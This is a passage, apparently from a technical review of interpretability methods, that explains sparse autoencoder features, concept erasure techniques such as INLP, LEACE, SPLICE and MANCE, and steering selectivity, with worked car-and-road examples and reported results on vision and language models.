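Splitting was more extreme in a language model. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied SAEs with about 65,000 features each, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. They searched for the smallest set of features that controls which country the model assigns to a city, using the RAVEL test described earlier. The search selected 2,828 features in a TopK SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in one with an L1 penalty. Between 40 and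 60 percent of the selected features were active in fewer than eight of the contexts tested, which fits the idea that many are specific to particular places. The search may have kept unnecessary features, so these counts are probably too high as a measure of splitting.

### The size of the dictionary

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, which affects the features they get. Klotz and colleagues tried sizes from 128 to 4,096. A larger dictionary has more chances of an accidental match, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score. After this correction, the best size on the bird photographs with CLIP was 256 for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK, 2,048 for TopK and 4,096 for JumpReLU. If the bird attributes were units that any good dictionary would find, the results should depend less on size and sparsity rule.

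To rule out matches that come from typical context, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as making a solid breast spotted, or to remove one kind of object from a COCO scene. After checking, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs. They tested whether adding an attribute switched on the features matched to it and whether removing it switched them off.

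Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test even as they matched the labels better. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response declined beyond about 1,000 features for most SAE types. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on its bird activations did best at the largest sizes. Overfitting may be part of the cause on the birds, because reconstruction error on new pictures rose with size for two of the four types.

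Klotz and colleagues also measured how often the features matched to other attributes switched on or off after an edit. This happened in 12 percent of cases on COCO and 21 percent on birds. They consider these rates low, but because each bird has dozens of annotated attributes, an edit to one would appear to change several others. The image generator may have caused some of these changes, since the researchers estimate that about 10 percent of the bird edits they had not inspected by hand were faulty.

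Larger dictionaries look better by a different measure. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared the units of Gemma-2-2B with SAE features on five text datasets, with labels such as news topic, emotion and part of speech. They took the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech and found that about 38 percent were shared by all four. When they did the same with features from an SAE with 16,000 entries, the share was about 18 percent.

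A shared unit might still respond at different strengths to different concepts, so they also compared the full distributions of its values. For *k* concepts with distributions *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the score is

*D* = √( [*H*(*M*) − average of *H*(*f*ᵢ)] / log₂ *k* ),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of spread, and *M* is the average of the distributions. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. Averaged over all units, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 across the five datasets. For the SAE with 16,000 features it ranged from 0.43 to 0.65, and for one with 65,000 features from 0.45 to 0.71. The larger SAE scored higher on every dataset.

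These results are compatible with those of Klotz and colleagues, because splitting a concept into narrower features improves this score. A feature that is active for only one concept gets a 1, even if it covers a tiny part of that concept. If a dictionary splits "car" into ten narrow features, each may be perfectly separable from "cat", but none is active for all cars. The two groups also disagree about what counts as a single concept. Fereidouni and colleagues give a high score to a feature that is weakly active for sports news and strongly active for business news, since its value distinguishes them. Klotz and colleagues ignore how strongly a feature is active, because they hold that a feature that encodes several concepts by strength has not separated them.

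Even at a fixed size, training does not always produce the same dictionary. In *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) trained SAEs several times from different random starting points and measured how well the features of one run correlated with their closest counterparts in another. For DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs, the average correlation was 0.59 for TopK and 0.20 for Matryoshka, where 1 would mean every feature reappeared. Agreement was much higher in some other settings.

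### Objects in pieces

In a vision transformer, an object such as a car usually covers many neighbouring patches, but an SAE typically processes each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this is why features often cover only part of an object, leaving holes in the middle, and why adjacent patches often have different features. The training loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged. This amounts to assuming that the concepts in one patch are independent of those in the next. The loss therefore does not favour one feature that covers the whole car over several that cover scattered parts of it.

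The assumption is false for DINOv2, where a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same picture. Mencattini and colleagues therefore split the dictionary into features for content that extends over a region and features for local detail. For the regional features they add a penalty proportional to

Σ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ|²,

where *s*ᵢ lists the amounts of these features in patch *i* and the sum runs over pairs of nearby patches. Suppose a car covers four patches in a row and only adjacent patches count as nearby. If one feature is active at strength 1 in all four, the sum is 0. If two features alternate, each of the three adjacent pairs contributes 2, and the sum is 6. The features for local detail get the opposite treatment, with a penalty for varying too little between neighbours.

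On synthetic data with known concepts, this version recovered the concepts better than an ordinary SAE in all 300 comparisons for each of three sparsity rules, and in 85 percent of comparisons for the L1 penalty. The synthetic concepts were designed to have the spatial structure that the method assumes, so the result mainly confirms that the method works when that assumption holds.

The test on real photographs used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every pixel. For each class, such as "sky" or "car", the researchers found the feature whose active patches best matched the labelled region and divided its F1 by that of a linear probe. The average ratio rose from 57.5 to 65.4 percent with a TopK rule, and it also rose with the other sparsity rules. But the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed fell from 70.4 to 52.4 percent.

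When the researchers added the spatial penalties to a control version that encodes each patch from its own activation, it also improved by about 6.5 points. This suggests that the independence assumption contributes to the fragmentation, and that the smoother maps don't come only from blurring by the new encoder, which reads neighbouring patches. The assumption can't be the only cause, because the best single features still reach only about two-thirds of the probe's score. The F1 score covers only pictures that contain the class, so it doesn't penalise a "car" feature for also being active on boats in pictures without cars.

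The same experiments show that reconstruction is a poor guide to how well features match concepts. When an ordinary TopK SAE could use 256 features per patch instead of 8, the variance it reconstructed rose from 61 to 91 percent, but the match with labelled classes fell from 58 to 48 percent of the probe's score. With an L1 penalty, the match fell from 52 to 28 percent. This is as expected from the example of the merged car and road, because the loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, and neither requires one feature per concept.

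### Features for operations

Some features may not stand for a category in the input. Hoang and colleagues looked for features involved in operations such as copying. In one task, the prompt contains a series of random words followed by a target word. When the series appears again later, the model has to produce the target word. Other tasks involve assigning labels to groups of random words, applying made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and translating single words. The correct answer changes from prompt to prompt, so a feature that is active throughout a task is unlikely to represent any particular answer.

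They kept the features that were active in at least 90 percent of the examples, which left between 4 and 78 per task. Then they switched these features off and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of other features with similar frequency and strength. In the labelling task, removing nine features of the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing the comparison sets left it at 93.6 percent on average. The effect was much smaller for some combinations of task and SAE. In the copying task, removing the selected features of the SAE with an L1 penalty left accuracy at 95.7 percent, against 98.3 percent for the comparison sets. None of the features selected for these tasks was among the thousands selected for countries.

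A copying feature is hard to name from the inputs that activate it most strongly, because the words in them have nothing in common. The feature might look polysemantic even though it does one consistent thing.

Hoang and colleagues also removed features one at a time and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next word changed. The change was similar across contexts for only 3 of the 239 features selected for the four tasks, and for 25 of the 10,632 country features with enough data, although one might expect such consistency from a feature that represents a fixed concept. Many of the others had no pattern that the researchers could classify. These results all come from a single layer of one small model, but a clear name for a feature is still weak evidence of what changing it will do.

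### Concepts that nobody labelled

Cornet and colleagues search for concepts without labels by looking for differences that recur between activations, instead of relying on sparsity. They pair activations at random, subtract one from the other in each pair, and group the differences into clusters. The average of each cluster becomes a concept vector. A single difference, such as that between the activations for a car on a road and a cat on a sofa, mixes many concepts, but averaging should cancel those that vary at random. The method gives rare, extreme differences less weight so that their clusters don't crowd out the rest.

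To compare methods, they extracted 6,144 concepts with each method and trained a simple classifier on each concept separately to predict a labelled attribute. A method's score is the lowest loss among its classifiers. Their method had the lowest loss of any unsupervised method on 13 of 20 tasks with images, text and audio. For comparison, they also report the loss of Fisher's linear discriminant, the supervised classifier from the previous section.

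| Task | New method | Best SAE | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes, DINOv2 | 0.0055 | 0.0096 | 0.0044 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, CLIP | 0.0128 | 0.0154 | 0.0083 |
| Genre of paintings, CLIP | 0.1230 | 0.1360 | 0.0976 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, DeBERTa | 0.6849 | 0.6836 | 0.6394 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, BART | 0.5974 | 0.5547 | 0.3473 |

The new method comes close to the supervised result on ImageNet with DINOv2, where a classifier that ignored the activations would have a loss of about 0.056 if the classes are equally common. It falls well short on film reviews with the language model DeBERTa. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 there, so neither the new method nor the best SAE found a useful direction for sentiment. The supervised method did worse than the new method at recognising names in text with another language model, BART, so it isn't a strict upper limit.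 All of the unsupervised methods had some help from labels, which were used to choose the best of the 6,144 concepts for each attribute.

Comparisons like this also favour supervised methods because they count only concepts that someone has labelled. The main argument for SAEs, despite their modest scores, is that researchers can use them to find things that nobody thought to look for. Cornet and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful concept without a matching label would score badly in their test. The bird data contain a plausible example. For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four strongest pictures had the wrong label, but all three birds were orange underneath. The features apparently represent orange plumage anywhere on the bird, a sensible category that the annotators did not use. The features for copying are a better example, because people would be unlikely to think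 of labelling copying in text, and removing these features had a large effect.

But the same bird and COCO pictures show how easy it is to see a concept that isn't there. Klotz and colleagues tested an existing measure of how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another, which is roughly what people judge when they name a feature. The average score was nearly the same for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, so a consistent set of pictures may be weak evidence that training found anything. Hoang and colleagues cite a related 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues: SAEs whose encoders and decoders kept their random starting values did about as well as trained ones at editing model behaviour and at predicting labels from a few features. Trained SAEs did clearly better in the annotation tests of Klotz and colleagues, so the comparison depends heavily on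 the test.

The evidence favours a probe for concepts that people can already label, such as "car". Linear probes trained with labels on the same bird attributes matched the annotations much better than any of the SAEs did. An SAE is more useful for suggesting concepts, which researchers can then test. For example, to test whether the orange feature represents orange plumage anywhere on a bird, they could label new photographs for orange plumage and check whether the feature is active on all the photographs that show it and on no others.

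## Erasing a concept from the activations

A probe can show that a layer contains information about cars, but not whether later layers use it. Erasure tests this by removing the information and running the rest of the network on what remains. If the network stops recognising cars but still handles other pictures as before, its output depended on the erased information, and that information was separate enough to remove on its own. If nothing changes, the network may not have used the information, or the erasure may have missed the part it used. If the network gets worse at everything, the erasure removed more than the information about cars.

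Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define a perfect erasure as one that sets the target concept's strength to zero and leaves every other concept's strength unchanged. They add that real procedures may also change the other concepts' strengths. The size of these changes depends partly on the method and partly on which concepts occur together in the data.

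### Two linear methods

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in 2020. As Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) describe it in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, the method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and then removes the part of each activation that the classifier reads. If *v* is the classifier's normal, the edited activation is

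*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a* / *v* · *v*) *v*.

INLP then trains a new classifier on the edited activations and repeats the procedure until no linear classifier can predict the concept.

In the invented two-dimensional layer from the earlier sections, a car adds (1, 0) and a road adds (0.6, 0.8). With little noise, the first classifier finds roughly (1, −0.75), the car's reading direction. Removing it leaves one number per picture, 0.6 × car + road. Cars still raise that number, so INLP runs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and leaves nothing in the layer. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so losing a few does less damage, but it loses them for the same reason. INLP removes the direction that reads the concept, which differs from the direction along which the concept was written.

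Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. It guarantees that no linear classifier that predicts the concept from the edited activations has a lower loss than one that makes the same guess for every input. Holstege and colleagues explain that the condition for this is zero covariance between the edited activations and the concept's label. For a concept with two values, that means the average edited activation is the same with the concept as without it.

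The guarantee holds for convex losses, which include the usual ones for training linear classifiers. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group of inputs is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. If both groups have the same average activation, a linear classifier gives them the same average score. Its average loss would therefore be no higher if it gave that score to every input.

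Many edits meet the condition, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least in terms of average squared distance. For a two-valued concept, the general solution simplifies to

*a*′ = *a* − [*v* · (*a* − *m*)] *δ*, with *v* = Σ⁻¹*δ* / (*δ* · Σ⁻¹*δ*).

Here *m* is the average activation, *δ* is the difference of means between inputs with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the units vary together. *v* points in the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant and is scaled so that *v* · *δ* = 1. LEACE measures the concept along *v* and subtracts along *δ*, whereas INLP uses the same direction for both.

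### What erasing the car does to the road

Suppose half of the pictures contain a car, and roads again appear in 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the others. The difference of means is (1.48, 0.64), as before, which is the car's writing direction plus 0.8 times the road's. The vector *v* is (1, −0.75), and its dot product with *a* − *m* is 0.5 for every picture with a car and −0.5 for every picture without one. LEACE therefore subtracts 0.5 times the car's writing direction and 0.4 times the road's from the activations for each picture with a car, and adds the same amounts to the activations for each picture without one.

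| Picture | Share of pictures | Car, before and after | Road, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and road | 45% | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.6 |
| Car, no road | 5% | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.4 |
| Road, no car | 5% | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 1.4 |
| Neither | 45% | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.4 |

The amount of car is now the same everywhere, as intended. But the variance of the road signal has fallen 64 percent, from 0.25 to 0.09. In the two most common kinds of picture, the gap between a road and no road has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so a small amount of noise could hide it.

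The loss follows from the correlation between the two labels, which is 0.8. We can split the road signal into a part that a linear formula predicts from "car" and a remainder that is uncorrelated with "car". The predictable part has 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance. After an erasure that meets LEACE's condition, anything computed linearly from the activations is uncorrelated with "car", so it can't contain the predictable part. Therefore, no linear edit that meets this condition can preserve more than 36 percent of the variance in roads.

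If cars and roads occurred independently, the difference of means would be (1, 0), and LEACE would leave the road signal untouched even though the two writing directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.6. LEACE damages the road signal because cars and roads are correlated in the data, not because of how the layer stores them.

The table also shows a limit of LEACE's guarantee. Someone who guesses "car" whenever the amount of road is above 0.5 is still right on 90 percent of the pictures. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because accuracy is not a convex loss, and a classifier trained in the usual way would not find this rule. The rule works because it detects roads, and roads usually come with cars. To prevent such guesses from working, an erasure would have to remove the roads too.

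### Protecting the other concept

Holstege and colleagues tried to limit this kind of damage with a method called SPLICE. It meets the same condition as LEACE but also exactly preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as "road".

Covariance depends on the size of a signal as well as its reliability, so SPLICE can restore it without undoing the loss of 64 percent. In the car-and-road layer, SPLICE multiplies the surviving part of the road signal by about 2.8, which restores the covariance but leaves the correlation between that signal and actual roads at 0.6. Holstege and colleagues prove that LEACE and SPLICE lead to identical predictions if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice between them matters when the later layers stay fixed, as they do when researchers use erasure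 to study a network.

In one such test, they edited the last layer of three Llama language models that were completing sentences about people with various professions. They wanted to stop the models from choosing "he" because of a stereotype, as with "plumber", while still letting them use facts about gender, as with "waiter" and "waitress". For each model, they estimated the factor by which a one-unit increase in a stereotype score or a factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so a factor of 1 means no effect. Every method reduced the factor for stereotypes from 3.6–4.0 to 0.8–0.9. The factor for facts varied much more. SAL, an older method, removes the same direction as LEACE but with a perpendicular projection.

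| Effect of factual gender | Before | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. But in the two Llama 2 models, it made the effect much stronger than it was originally, which fits the amplification in the car-and-road example. Holstege and colleagues saw something similar when they erased smiling from photographs of faces while protecting glasses. The smiling and glasses labels matched as often as the car and road labels do. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where much of the interest in erasure lies.

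### Nonlinear erasure

LEACE makes the two groups' averages equal, but the groups can still differ in other ways. In the table, pictures with a car have road amounts of 0.6 and −0.4, while those without have 1.4 and 0.4. A nonlinear classifier could learn these four values and identify every picture with a car.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore try to make the whole distribution of activations the same in both groups. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a subspace in which activations with and without the concept are hard to tell apart, and discards everything outside it. To compare the groups, it uses a similarity between two activations, *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−|*x* − *y*|² / 2σ²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The distance between the groups is

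*D*² = average *k* within group 1 + average *k* within group 2 − 2 × average *k* between the groups.

With unlimited data, this is zero only if the distributions are identical. The best-performing version of LEOPARD first applies a form of LEACE and then searches for the subspace.

The main test used about 399,000 short biographies labeled by gender and by 28 professions. Before erasure, a nonlinear probe predicted gender from BERT's activations with 99.4 percent accuracy. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9 percent, close to the 53.5 percent from always guessing the same gender, but profession accuracy also fell, from 80.0 to 65.5 percent. When it kept only 50 dimensions, accuracy was 54.1 percent for both gender and profession. Compared with the 150-dimension version, two earlier nonlinear methods had slightly higher gender accuracy, at 58.8 and 56.4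 percent, and lower profession accuracy, at 55.6 and 51.4 percent. But the earlier methods erased more on a second measure, how hard it is for a probe to learn gender from the edited activations.

Some loss is unavoidable here because some professions have many more women or men than others. A second test gives a better estimate of the loss caused by the method itself. It used tweets in African-American or Standard American English, balanced so that dialect did not predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. LEOPARD reduced accuracy on dialect from 88.0 to 57.2 percent, but accuracy on sentiment still fell from 75.8 to 70.2 percent. The two earlier methods removed more of the dialect information and kept more of the sentiment, with accuracies of 53.7 and 73.9 percent. Much of LEOPARD's loss came from being able only to discard dimensions, whereas the earlier methods can bend the space.

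*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) addresses a different concern, that an edit might produce activations unlike any from real inputs and so damage concepts that nobody thought to protect. It trains a nonlinear probe to detect the concept and finds the change to each activation that would most reduce the probe's ability to do so. It then looks up the most similar activations from real inputs and keeps only the part of the change along the main directions in which these neighbours differ from one another. The size of each step depends on how far away the neighbours are. After many steps, with the probe retrained every eight rounds, little of the concept should remain.

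Avitan and colleagues tested this on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They measured leakage, the number of percentage points by which a newly trained nonlinear probe beats a constant guess, and allowed accuracy on a control concept to drop by at most 1 point. Adding MANCE to LEACE reduced average leakage from 19.1 points to 1.5, and adding it to INLP reduced leakage from 15.2 points to 1.8. A version of the method that could move activations in any direction left 5.7 points of leakage and kept control accuracy within the limit in only 20 of 39 cases, which supports keeping edits close to natural activations.

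They also erased 40 face attributes from CLIP's activations. The controls for each attribute were either the five other attributes most correlated with it or the five least correlated. The best version of MANCE kept the average loss within 1 point for 39 attributes with the least correlated controls, but for only 19 with the most correlated ones. For "male", the most correlated control was "wearing lipstick", with an absolute correlation of about 0.80, the same as between cars and roads.

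When the erased concept is correlated with the controls, very low leakage is hard to reconcile with intact controls. In the biographies, the best version of MANCE reduced the probe's accuracy on gender to chance in 12 of the 13 language models, while accuracy on professions fell by no more than 5 points. But gender can be guessed from profession better than chance, just as "car" can be guessed from "road". The probe that measured leakage may have missed this connection because it was small, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and trained only briefly. Avitan and colleagues describe leakage as a measurement with one kind of probe, not a guarantee.

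### Tests with independent concepts

When concepts are correlated, damage to roads may come from the data or from the method, which makes failures hard to interpret. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) avoided this problem in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* by drawing pictures in which the concepts were independent by design. Each picture had one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. Each of the 18 combinations was a class with a made-up name. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines.

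They ran the pictures through five image networks and trained linear classifiers on the final activations to predict the class. Then they erased one concept, such as layout, with a single round of INLP. Probes could no longer read the layout but in most cases could still read the shape and the outline, so by that measure the concepts were separable. But the classifiers could still distinguish classes that differed only in layout, with accuracy far above chance. Additional rounds of INLP also damaged the concepts it was supposed to leave alone.

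Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifiers relied on a different part of the activation from the one the probes read. They also say the erasure itself may have failed. The car-and-road layer shows how erasure could fail even when the concepts are independent. After one round of INLP, the probe that used (1, −0.75) reads nothing, but the layer still contains 0.6 × car + road, and a classifier with other weights can still use the car's contribution. The second round removes the car's contribution, along with the road's.

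A later project, *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, used the same pictures with a CLIP vision transformer and found the same problem with INLP. It also tested RLACE, which trains a classifier to predict the concept while adjusting the erased directions to make that prediction as hard as possible. RLACE reduced the accuracy of the probes and the classifiers together, which is evidence that the classifiers used the erased information. Concepts it did not target largely survived. So at least part of the 2022 result was due to the erasure method, not to a lack of connection between the concepts and the output.

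RLACE needed careful tuning, however. Removing one direction was not enough, while removing 15 or more hurt performance. Training for 10,000 steps often worked better than the default of 75,000. The project also included experiments that changed a concept instead of erasing it, by adjusting the activations until a probe predicted a different value. In many cases, this changed the predicted class as intended. Layout was the easiest concept to change and outline the hardest.

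### Erasing in one place

All these tests edit an activation that summarises the whole input, but earlier layers have a separate activation for each part of a picture. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) tested how long an edit confined to one place remains effective. They used pictures of birds against land or water, and of cars in urban or rural scenes with an extra object nearby. Image classifiers trained on such data often rely on the background, which they call a cue.

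For each picture, they made a copy without the cue and ran both through the same classifier. They replaced the original's activations at the cue's location with the copy's, one layer at a time, and let the original run continue. They then divided the resulting drop in the class score by the drop from removing the cue from the picture itself. A value of 1 means both drops were equal, and 0 means the replacement had no effect.

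In early layers, the replacement largely undid the effect of the cue. In 86 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the network, the value later fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers. This happened at a median of 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network. By then, other parts of the activation contained enough information about the cue to maintain its effect.

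The full title says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", which suggests more than the experiment found. When Wang and Lu removed a cue from the picture, the class score dropped, and they kept only cases where it dropped by at least a minimum amount. The cue's effect persisted when they edited the activations only at its original location, after the network had already processed it. Some of this persistence is inevitable in a standard vision transformer, which predicts the class from one extra token, so the patch activations in its last layer no longer affect the output.

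This means that erasing "car" in a late layer from the patches that show a car may have little effect on the output, even if the erasure is perfect in those patches. Researchers would have to edit the other positions too, or intervene in an earlier layer. Otherwise, they could mistake the unchanged output for evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

### What counts as absent

Erasure is supposed to show what the network would do if the concept were absent, but LEACE sets the concept to its average over the data. In the example, this gives every picture half a car, including those that had none, and no real picture has this value. If a later layer responds to anything above 0.3 of a car, it will now detect a car in every picture.

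Canizales and colleagues face a similar problem. They measure a concept's strength relative to an average, so the strength can be negative. Erasing a concept sets its strength to zero. For some pictures of ships, they could change the network's answer by erasing "bay", which had a positive strength, together with "countryside", which had a negative one. Erasing "countryside" raised its strength to zero, which made the activation more like that of a countryside picture.

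For other concepts, such as a person's age or the layout of a set of shapes, it isn't clear what absence would mean. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for methods that estimate how much a concept affects a language model's predictions. They generated texts from known concept values, then changed one value and generated each text again, keeping everything else fixed except the concepts that depend on it. They judged the estimates against the difference between a model's predictions for the two texts. The benchmark has three tasks: screening job applications, predicting workplace violence, and identifying diseases from descriptions of symptoms. They used LEACE only for the disease task, because a symptom can be absent.

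LEACE did poorly even there. Its average error was 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best method, which finds a similar text with the other value of the concept. When Toker and colleagues tested whether the methods correctly ranked the effects of two changes, LEACE agreed with the reference in 46 percent of comparisons and the best method in 75 percent. LEACE's figures cover only open models, so the comparison is not exact. LEACE may have done poorly partly because the symptoms in these texts are correlated. The disease determines them, so erasing one symptom would remove part of the others. Another possible reason is that erasure leaves an average amount of dizziness rather than none.

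For a concept like layout or age, researchers can ask a more specific question by replacing one value with another, such as a horizontal layout with a ring. The RAVEL test does this with the attributes of cities. The result depends on the replacement, but the network encounters each value in real inputs.

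## Steering one concept and measuring the others

Steering means adding more of a concept to an activation instead of removing it. The simplest way is to add a multiple of the concept's direction and let the rest of the network run. If adding the "bridge" direction makes a language model mention bridges in answer to unrelated questions, that direction affects its output. But the same change might also make the text more cheerful or shift it into the past tense, and most steering tests don't check for this.

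Mueller and colleagues checked whether steering one concept affected others, and found the side effects described in the first section. How much we can conclude about isolation from this depends on what they measured and how they combined the measurements.

### Sentences with four known concepts

To measure the side effects of steering one concept, researchers need labels for the other concepts too. Mueller and colleagues therefore generated sentences from a grammar that fills templates with words. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They made 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

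The grammar also determined which concepts occurred together. Some training sets included extra positive sentences about science, so that the correlation between "positive" and "science" ranged from 0 to 1. This reproduces the problem of cars and roads under controlled conditions. The test sentences had no such correlations.

They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million weights, and Gemma-2-2B, which has more than two billion. They then trained linear probes and four types of SAE on the activations. Three types reconstruct activations from a middle layer: one with an L1 penalty, one with a TopK rule, and SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about the shape of a concept in activation space. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), reconstructs the difference between two sentences' activations at the last layer. For comparison, they included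 public SAEs trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

### One concept per feature, several features per concept

For each concept, Mueller and colleagues found the feature whose value correlated most with the label. Probes did much better than single SAE features until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. The SSAEs did not get worse even at a correlation of 1. The public SAEs did about as well as those trained on the artificial sentences, so a large general dataset may be an adequate substitute for text built around the concepts of interest.

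A single feature could do badly because it mixes several concepts or because the concept is spread over several features. To find out which, they trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the features and recorded *R*ᵢⱼ, the importance of feature *i* for concept *j*. The disentanglement of a feature is

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ log *R*ᵢⱼ,

where the importances of the feature add up to 1 across the concepts. A feature that helps to predict only one concept scores 1, and a feature that is equally important for all four scores 0. One that is equally important for two of the four scores 0.5. Completeness uses the same formula with the sum over features instead of concepts, so it is 1 if a single feature carries all the importance for a concept and falls as more features share it.

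All the SAEs had high disentanglement, meaning that most features responded to one concept. They had low completeness because each concept was spread over many features, the splitting described earlier. Mueller and colleagues estimated how many features each concept used by training probes limited to a set number of features. For most SAEs, accuracy levelled off at about ten features per concept. With an L1 penalty, it was still rising between 10 and 50 features, even though concepts like past tense are among the simplest.

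### Calculating a selectivity score

Most features responded to a single concept, so Mueller and colleagues tested whether steering a feature would also affect only that concept. For each concept, they took the feature that correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They decoded the result and added back whatever the SAE had originally failed to reconstruct, so that the only change came from the feature. Then they used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

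With Δ for a change in log-odds, the selectivity score from the first section is

*S* = |Δ(target)| / Σ |Δ(other)|.

The sum leaves out other values of the target's own concept, because "news" has to become less likely when "science" becomes more likely. Here is an invented result for steering the "science" feature:

| Concept | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Domain | science +2.0 |
| Voice | active +0.2, passive −0.2 |
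| Tense | present +0.5, past −0.5 |
| Sentiment | positive +0.9, neutral −0.3, negative −0.6 |

The side effects add up to 0.4 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 3.2, so the selectivity is 2.0 / 3.2, or about 0.63. It is below 1, even though "science" moved more than twice as far as anything else, because the side effects are summed over seven terms. A shift from past to present tense also counts twice in that sum, once for each tense.

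The mean scores of 0.25 to 0.84 given earlier cover three types of SAE, two models and two levels of correlation. For a domain, the sum includes seven other values, so a score of 0.25 means the average side effect was 57 percent as large as the intended effect, and a score of 0.84 means it was 17 percent as large. The best feature scored above 1 in only two of the 12 combinations, with a maximum of 1.29.

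These scores also depend on how many other concepts the researchers measure. If they had labelled seven more values with side effects of the same average size, every domain's score would have been half as large. Scores from studies with different sets of concepts therefore can't be compared without correcting for this.

Independence reverses the comparison by dividing the change in "science" caused by its own feature by the summed changes in "science" caused by the seven features for voice, tense and sentiment. If its own feature changed "science" by 2.0 and the other seven changed it by 0.4 each, its independence would be 2.0 / 2.8, or about 0.71. The measured means ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, so a typical concept responded to many features besides its own.

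### Where the side effects come from

Correlations in the SAE's training data do not seem to be the main cause. When Mueller and colleagues increased the correlation between "positive" and "science" from 0.1 to 0.9, mean selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. By contrast, erasing cars with LEACE damaged the road signal only because cars and roads were correlated in the data.

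A more likely explanation is that disentanglement and steering involve different vectors. Disentanglement mainly tests the encoder's reading directions, while steering adds a writing direction, the dictionary vector. The amount of a feature can track "science" closely even if its dictionary vector also points partly along directions that later layers read as sentiment or tense.

The strength of the intervention may also contribute. Setting a feature to five times its highest value in the training data moves the activation well outside the normal range, and Mueller and colleagues did not report selectivity for weaker steering. They also steered only SAE features, so their results don't show whether steering with a probe direction or a difference of means would have been more selective.

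### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. They call two features disjoint if the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects:

Δ(both) = Δ(first alone) + Δ(second alone).

For "science" and "positive", at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, the sums of their separate effects predicted the combined effects almost perfectly. *R*², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, was between 0.98 and 1.00. The features barely interacted, but each one still affected several concepts.

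These results are compatible because the effects of steering two concepts can add up even when steering each one also changes the other. Suppose steering "science" raises the log-odds of "science" by 2.0 and of "positive" by 0.9, while steering "positive" raises the log-odds of "positive" by 1.8 and of "science" by 0.6. If the effects add, steering both raises "science" by 2.6 and "positive" by 2.7, exactly as predicted. But neither feature isolates its concept, because that would require the 0.9 and the 0.6 to be zero.

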